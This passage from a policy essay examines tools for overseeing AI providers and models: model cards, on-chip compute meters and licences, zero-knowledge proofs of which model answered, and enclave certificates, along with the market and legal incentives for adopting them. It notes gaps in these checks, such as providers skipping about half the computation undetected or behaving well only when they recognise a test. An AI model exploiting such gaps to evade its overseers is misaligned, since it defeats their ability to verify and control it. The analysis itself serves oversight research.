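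On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Evals platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers would be unable to change their tests after 31 October, and the dashboard would shut down on 30 November. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) had promoted a new set of developer tools as a way to avoid "manual eval pipelines" and other chores. The company added a notice to that announcement saying that it was winding down Evals and another product, Agent Builder.

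None of these notices gives a reason. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had bought a competing product. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI applications for faults and security weaknesses. In June, OpenAI (2026) advised Evals customers to move to Promptfoo, which it described as more flexible and portable. Closing one of two overlapping products is an ordinary business decision and need not mean that OpenAI has lost interest in testing.

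The replacement, Promptfoo, may even suit an auditor better because it is open source and customers can keep their tests in a file alongside their own code, where OpenAI can't delete them. But the move can interrupt the record. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to recreate each test by hand and warns that some scores may not match the old ones. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer posting as cboisen could not find the export function that OpenAI had seemed to promise in the guide, and could download only a file of past results. An auditor comparing scores from before and after the move could not be sure whether the product had changed or only the grading.

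OpenAI also retires the models themselves. It promises at least six months' notice for most models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026. Some customers can arrange to keep a retired model running, but other outsiders can no longer repeat the tests in its card. The European code requires companies to keep their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, but it doesn't require them to keep the model available for testing.

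### Why an imperfect form was useful

Defenders of model cards can reply that the laws would have been harder to write without them. By the time EU and California legislators took up the subject, companies had been publishing cards for years, so they could hardly argue that describing a model's uses, limits and test results was impossible or would ruin them. SB 53 explicitly lets developers include the required information in model cards or system cards.

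Attempts to measure the cards' failings also helped. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index, published in 2023, influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could see which topics companies covered voluntarily and which would need a legal requirement.

The European form now seems to be influencing model cards in turn. Google's 2026 card has sections on the earlier models the new one builds on and on how the company distributes it, and it uses the AI Act's term "downstream providers". The 2025 card had none of these. Google does not explain the additions, but they closely match fields in the form.

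A familiar format can also limit what lawmakers think to require. The European form still describes one model at a time, in the developer's own words. California's law goes further by requiring summaries of the risks from models in internal use, which no company had been including in its product cards. That requirement is based more on the risk reports than on the two-page model card that Mitchell and colleagues designed.

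## Oversight tools that customers do not pay for

Lawmakers who wanted companies to describe their models could start from the model cards that companies already published, but they would have no existing product to start from if they wanted a meter inside every AI chip. Researchers have designed such meters and found ways to prove which model wrote an answer, though by late 2026 these tools had few buyers or none.

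### Meters and limits inside chips

A cloud bill counts hours, so an overseer has to guess how busy the chips were. A meter on the chip would count the operations directly. In the April study of hardware, Ansari compares the main designs:

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | An overseer reads the counts that the chip already keeps | Their designers meant them for debugging, and the chip's firmware can reach them |
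| Security blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits spread over the chip each hold an allowance of computation | Each block is physically exposed |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a tamper-proof case checks everything entering and leaving the AI chip | It may slow the chip, and nobody has published how much |

The security blocks would work through licences. A block produces a random number, and the overseer signs a licence that includes it, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a key fixed in the silicon and lets the chip run until the licence's allowance is used up. The block then disables the circuit it guards, and the chip stops working properly.

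In the earlier billing example, 10,000 chips each performed about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If each chip were licensed for 10^21 operations, the cluster could perform 10^25, the European threshold. It would reach that total after about 29 days, and the owner would then need new licences. The overseer would no longer have to assume how busy the chips were, but still wouldn't know whether the work had gone into one model or many.

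Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget for each block is tight once engineers add protection against attackers who manipulate the voltage or measure the power draw. As of April, nobody had manufactured the blocks or the guarantee processor, or tested either against physical attack. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described enforcement hardware as mostly policy proposals.

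Chip makers can build licensing into their chips when it earns them money. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. A limit on AI training would bring in no such fee, and buyers would pay for a chip that might stop in the middle of an expensive job. The limit could also drive away foreign customers, and NVIDIA has assured them that its chips contain no kill switches. The people who would benefit from the limit, such as possible victims of a dangerous model, are not buying the chips.

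A company worried about losing control of its own model might pay for a narrower version. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows it only when necessary, partly to guard against a powerful model acting as an insider threat. But the company would presumably control when the chip slows the model, so the chip would not restrain the company itself.

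### The gap for treaties

Ansari's April study covers twenty hardware tools and rates how well each suits national regulation, a deal between two states, a wider treaty, and industry's own rules. National regulators can begin with billing records, identity checks and the power to close accounts. A treaty between rivals needs on-chip meters, off-switches, guarantee processors and proof of how a company trained a model. Ansari rated all of these as needing research because they lack working prototypes. On-site inspection is the main tool that suits a treaty and is possible now.

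Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip tools, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain them. If work had begun when Ansari's study appeared, the tools would come into wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

Governments may have limited time to demand new features in chips. They have this leverage because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Ansari expects it to weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one, as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to train models across scattered machines.

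These dates are rough, and the ratings are one person's reading of published work, so they don't account for any secret projects. AI systems might also speed up the design work, but they would do less to shorten the second four years, which depend on how quickly owners replace their chips.

Proofs of training have advanced since April. One older system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of a small image model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), published in October, avoids this by certifying the outcome of training rather than every step, which makes it practical for much larger models. But its benchmarks used made-up numbers as inputs, and an inspector would probably still need another way to count the computation.

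### Proving which model answered

A customer who sends a prompt to a model gets back only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or dropping the start of a long conversation. Some companies do make such substitutions. Moonshot, for example, forwarded some requests to Claude without its customers' knowledge.

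A mathematical proof can rule this out without special hardware. In outline:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights.

2. It runs the model in whole-number arithmetic. The small rounding differences in ordinary AI arithmetic could change one word and, with it, everything that follows.

3. It records the intermediate values of the calculation, which can run to hundreds of billions for a long conversation.

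4. Its software answers random challenges about those values, and the answers form the proof.

5. The customer checks the proof against the published fingerprint, without running the model.

Random challenges work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C, and each has a thousand rows and columns. Recomputing C the obvious way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime near two billion, a table C with even one wrong entry will pass this check at most about once in two billion tries. The real systems extend this idea so that the checker doesn't need the tables. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

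*NanoZK* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collect older figures for how long proofs for language models take, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the newest. The teams used different hardware, so the times show only the general trend.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | About the size of GPT-2 | 67 minutes | *NanoZK* |
| zkGPT | About the size of GPT-2 | 22 seconds | *NanoZK* |
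| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1 second for about 111 tokens | Solberg |

At zkPyTorch's speed, 4,096 tokens would take a week.

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses in consumer products, in the company's own security and in checking limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs take up only about 19 megabytes per request. But according to Solberg, the default proof covers only one token, and an optional check of a whole reply is less strict. FlashProve also can't detect when a provider has cut a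 reply short.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token and the stopping rule, but if a company used it for a secret model, the proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 requests. It therefore suits open models, whose weights anyone can already download. An auditor with enough chips could rerun such a model, so Sable mainly helps auditors who lack the chips, since one processor core can check a proof in under a minute.

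### Why few customers want proofs

Generating a proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Song puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial set-up takes to read a prompt. No business would accept that overhead for every customer-service reply. In September, before FlashProve appeared, Ansari rated such proofs as needing research, and none of the four large providers in that study offered them.

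Cost would matter much less to an auditor who checked only a sample. Solberg prices the proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 500 such requests would cost $32. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who checked 500 answers at random would catch it with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If the provider did so for only 0.1% of its answers, the auditor's chance of catching it with 500 checks would fall to 39%.

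Checking a leading model would cost more, and the provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor wanted. The provider would also have to keep the prompts until the auditor chose, which conflicts with zero data retention. Still, at these prices, the lack of demand for the sample is the larger obstacle.

Accuracy is another obstacle. In one test, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 produced a different next token from the original at about 14% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored close to the originals on standard exams, so the answers may be just as good. But the proofs would cover what customers receive only if the provider served the whole-number version.

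Song tries to avoid this by leaving the commercial model unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of its work, with some allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and pass every time. Song defends this limit by noting that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching models, affect most of the work at once. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

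Those settings suit a customer who worries about being overcharged. An overseer may care about a single altered answer, but Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full computation.

Blockchain businesses have had the best reason to pay for these tools. A program that moves money on a blockchain can't rely on lawsuits or office visits to hold an AI provider to account, so it needs evidence it can check by itself. *Toward Web 4.0* describes two technical standards, one for checking proofs of AI output on a blockchain and one for AI-made digital collectibles. Much of the progress in cryptographic proofs came from the blockchain industry, and FlashProve's team includes people from two of its companies, StarkWare and Succinct. Most other customers can complain, sue or switch suppliers, and that seems to be enough for them.

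### Certificates for each output

A certificate from the hardware would cost the provider far less than a mathematical proof. The provider would run the model in a secure enclave that signed a statement with each answer, listing the prompt, the answer, a hash of the weights and the enclave's configuration. A reader could later check the signature and use attestation to confirm that the signing key belonged to the approved software.

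The reader would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as with any attestation. Song adds that the method depends on chips with confidential computing and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. But the enclave is essential, because without it the reader would have only the suspected company's word that a signed receipt is accurate.

In September Ansari estimated that these certificates needed five to ten more years, and found that none of the four large providers offered them. That estimate may be too pessimistic for models that fit in the enclaves already for rent. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an online survey, lists Modelwrap, a tool from the hosting company Tinfoil that ties a fingerprint of the weights to an enclave's attestation. Modelwrap covers much of what a certificate needs, but most companies can offer an auditor much less. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge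 proofs over inference*, the proof available in production is a log, and Amazon's Bedrock doesn't log requests unless the customer turns logging on.

Certificates are cheap to issue, so their absence has more to do with incentives. A provider that issued them could no longer change models quietly, which it may do to handle a surge in requests or to save money. Its customers have less need for certificates because they can run their own tests and leave if quality drops. A job applicant rejected with the help of an AI model might want to know which version scored them, but the employer pays for the service.

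### Finding or creating a market

In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that much of the demand already exists. Developers want people to believe their claims about a model, data centres want to show that nobody has tampered with the work they host, and customers want the model they paid for. They compare this with the used-car market, where buyers were reluctant to buy before the odometer because they could not tell how far a car had travelled.

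The odometer comparison is useful, but it also shows that a market can leave oversight incomplete. Drivers wanted odometers for their own use, and sellers learned to turn them back, so in 1972 the United States made tampering a federal offence. Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that the market will build their preferred tool, the guarantee processor, because no company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives.

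Proof that a provider serves the advertised model looks like the best first product, because a substitution directly harms the customer. dcolley notes that contracts for AI services typically don't tie the bill to the weights that ran. But cheaper checks may satisfy most of this demand. Moonshot, for example, publishes a test that compares how well other companies run its open Kimi models. This test catches a badly run copy, which is what a software firm cares about, but it would miss a provider that behaved well only when it recognised the test.

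Governments could also change what customers want. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the American security think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease recommend doing this through rules on transparency, legal liability, insurance and public purchasing. They expect governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge the risks. Changes in customer demand would not affect models that companies use only internally, because these models have no customers. Gertz and Kilcrease are most worried about these models and want companies to report severe risks from them to the government.

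Public purchasing has the best record of getting companies to adopt standards. American federal agencies require cloud services to meet a security standard called FedRAMP, and Ansari found that Anthropic lists certification at the highest level, through a version of Bedrock built for government. Companies evidently get certified when a large customer insists. But the certificate covers the security of the service and doesn't verify which model answered. An agency could require that verification in its contracts, starting with models small enough to run in today's enclaves.

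Clearer liability would make a developer or its customer pay for harm to outsiders, so both would have a reason to prevent it. CNAS wants legislation to settle in advance who is responsible, instead of leaving the question to years of lawsuits. Liability could increase demand for records, since a company with a signed certificate could show that its supplier had switched models. It could also reduce demand, because a company that expects to be sued may prefer not to create evidence against itself. To counter that, a law would have to make missing records count against the company.

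In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue that insurers will demand standards and audits before covering AI, because insurers pay when something goes wrong. All three founded a company that sells such insurance, so they would profit if this happened. The argument is reasonable for ordinary losses, such as refunds that a chatbot promised without its owner's approval. An insurer that sees many such claims can learn which precautions work and charge less to companies that take them.

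The insurance incentive is much weaker for rare disasters. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has little financial reason to care whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion. Thousands of customers may also rely on the same model, so one fault could produce all their claims at once. Insurers can also protect themselves by not covering AI at all. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Those exclusions give customers a reason to look for specialist cover, but they aren't evidence that insurers were ready to pay for proofs or chip meters.

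### Public money and legal mandates

Ammann and Dalrymple want a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build an open prototype of the guarantee processor and test it in realistic conditions. That is less than the $48 million it would cost to rent the chips in the billing example. They argue for public money on the grounds that safety benefits many people who will never buy an AI chip, so companies spend too little on it. Grants have already supported PySyft, the oversight software used in the Gemini tests, through years when it had no market.

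Getting a design into commercial chips is harder than building a prototype. Ammann and Dalrymple expect chip makers to take over a proven design, which seems plausible for the functions customers want, such as protecting model weights from theft. But a limit on training would offer the chip's buyer nothing even if it worked, so chip makers would probably leave it out unless a law required it.

Ansari warns against passing such a law too early, because rules that depend on tools nobody has built cannot be enforced and make the regulator look weak. But without the prospect of a law, companies have little reason to help with the research. A government could address both problems by paying for prototypes now and making the requirement depend on independent tests, much as CSET proposes for location checks. Certificates could be required sooner. In the September study, Ansari attributes the lack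 of enclaves in the large providers' services to the companies' choices rather than missing technology, and estimates that they could comply with a mandate within two to three years.

Whoever issues the licences for off-switches can shut down another country's data centres. Ansari expects other states to reject any design that gives this power to one government, a problem that money won't solve. One proposal would require most or all of a group of governments to approve a large training run before it could start, like the rule that two people must agree to launch a nuclear weapon. Nobody has built a prototype of that system either, or settled what the chips should do if one of the governments stops responding.
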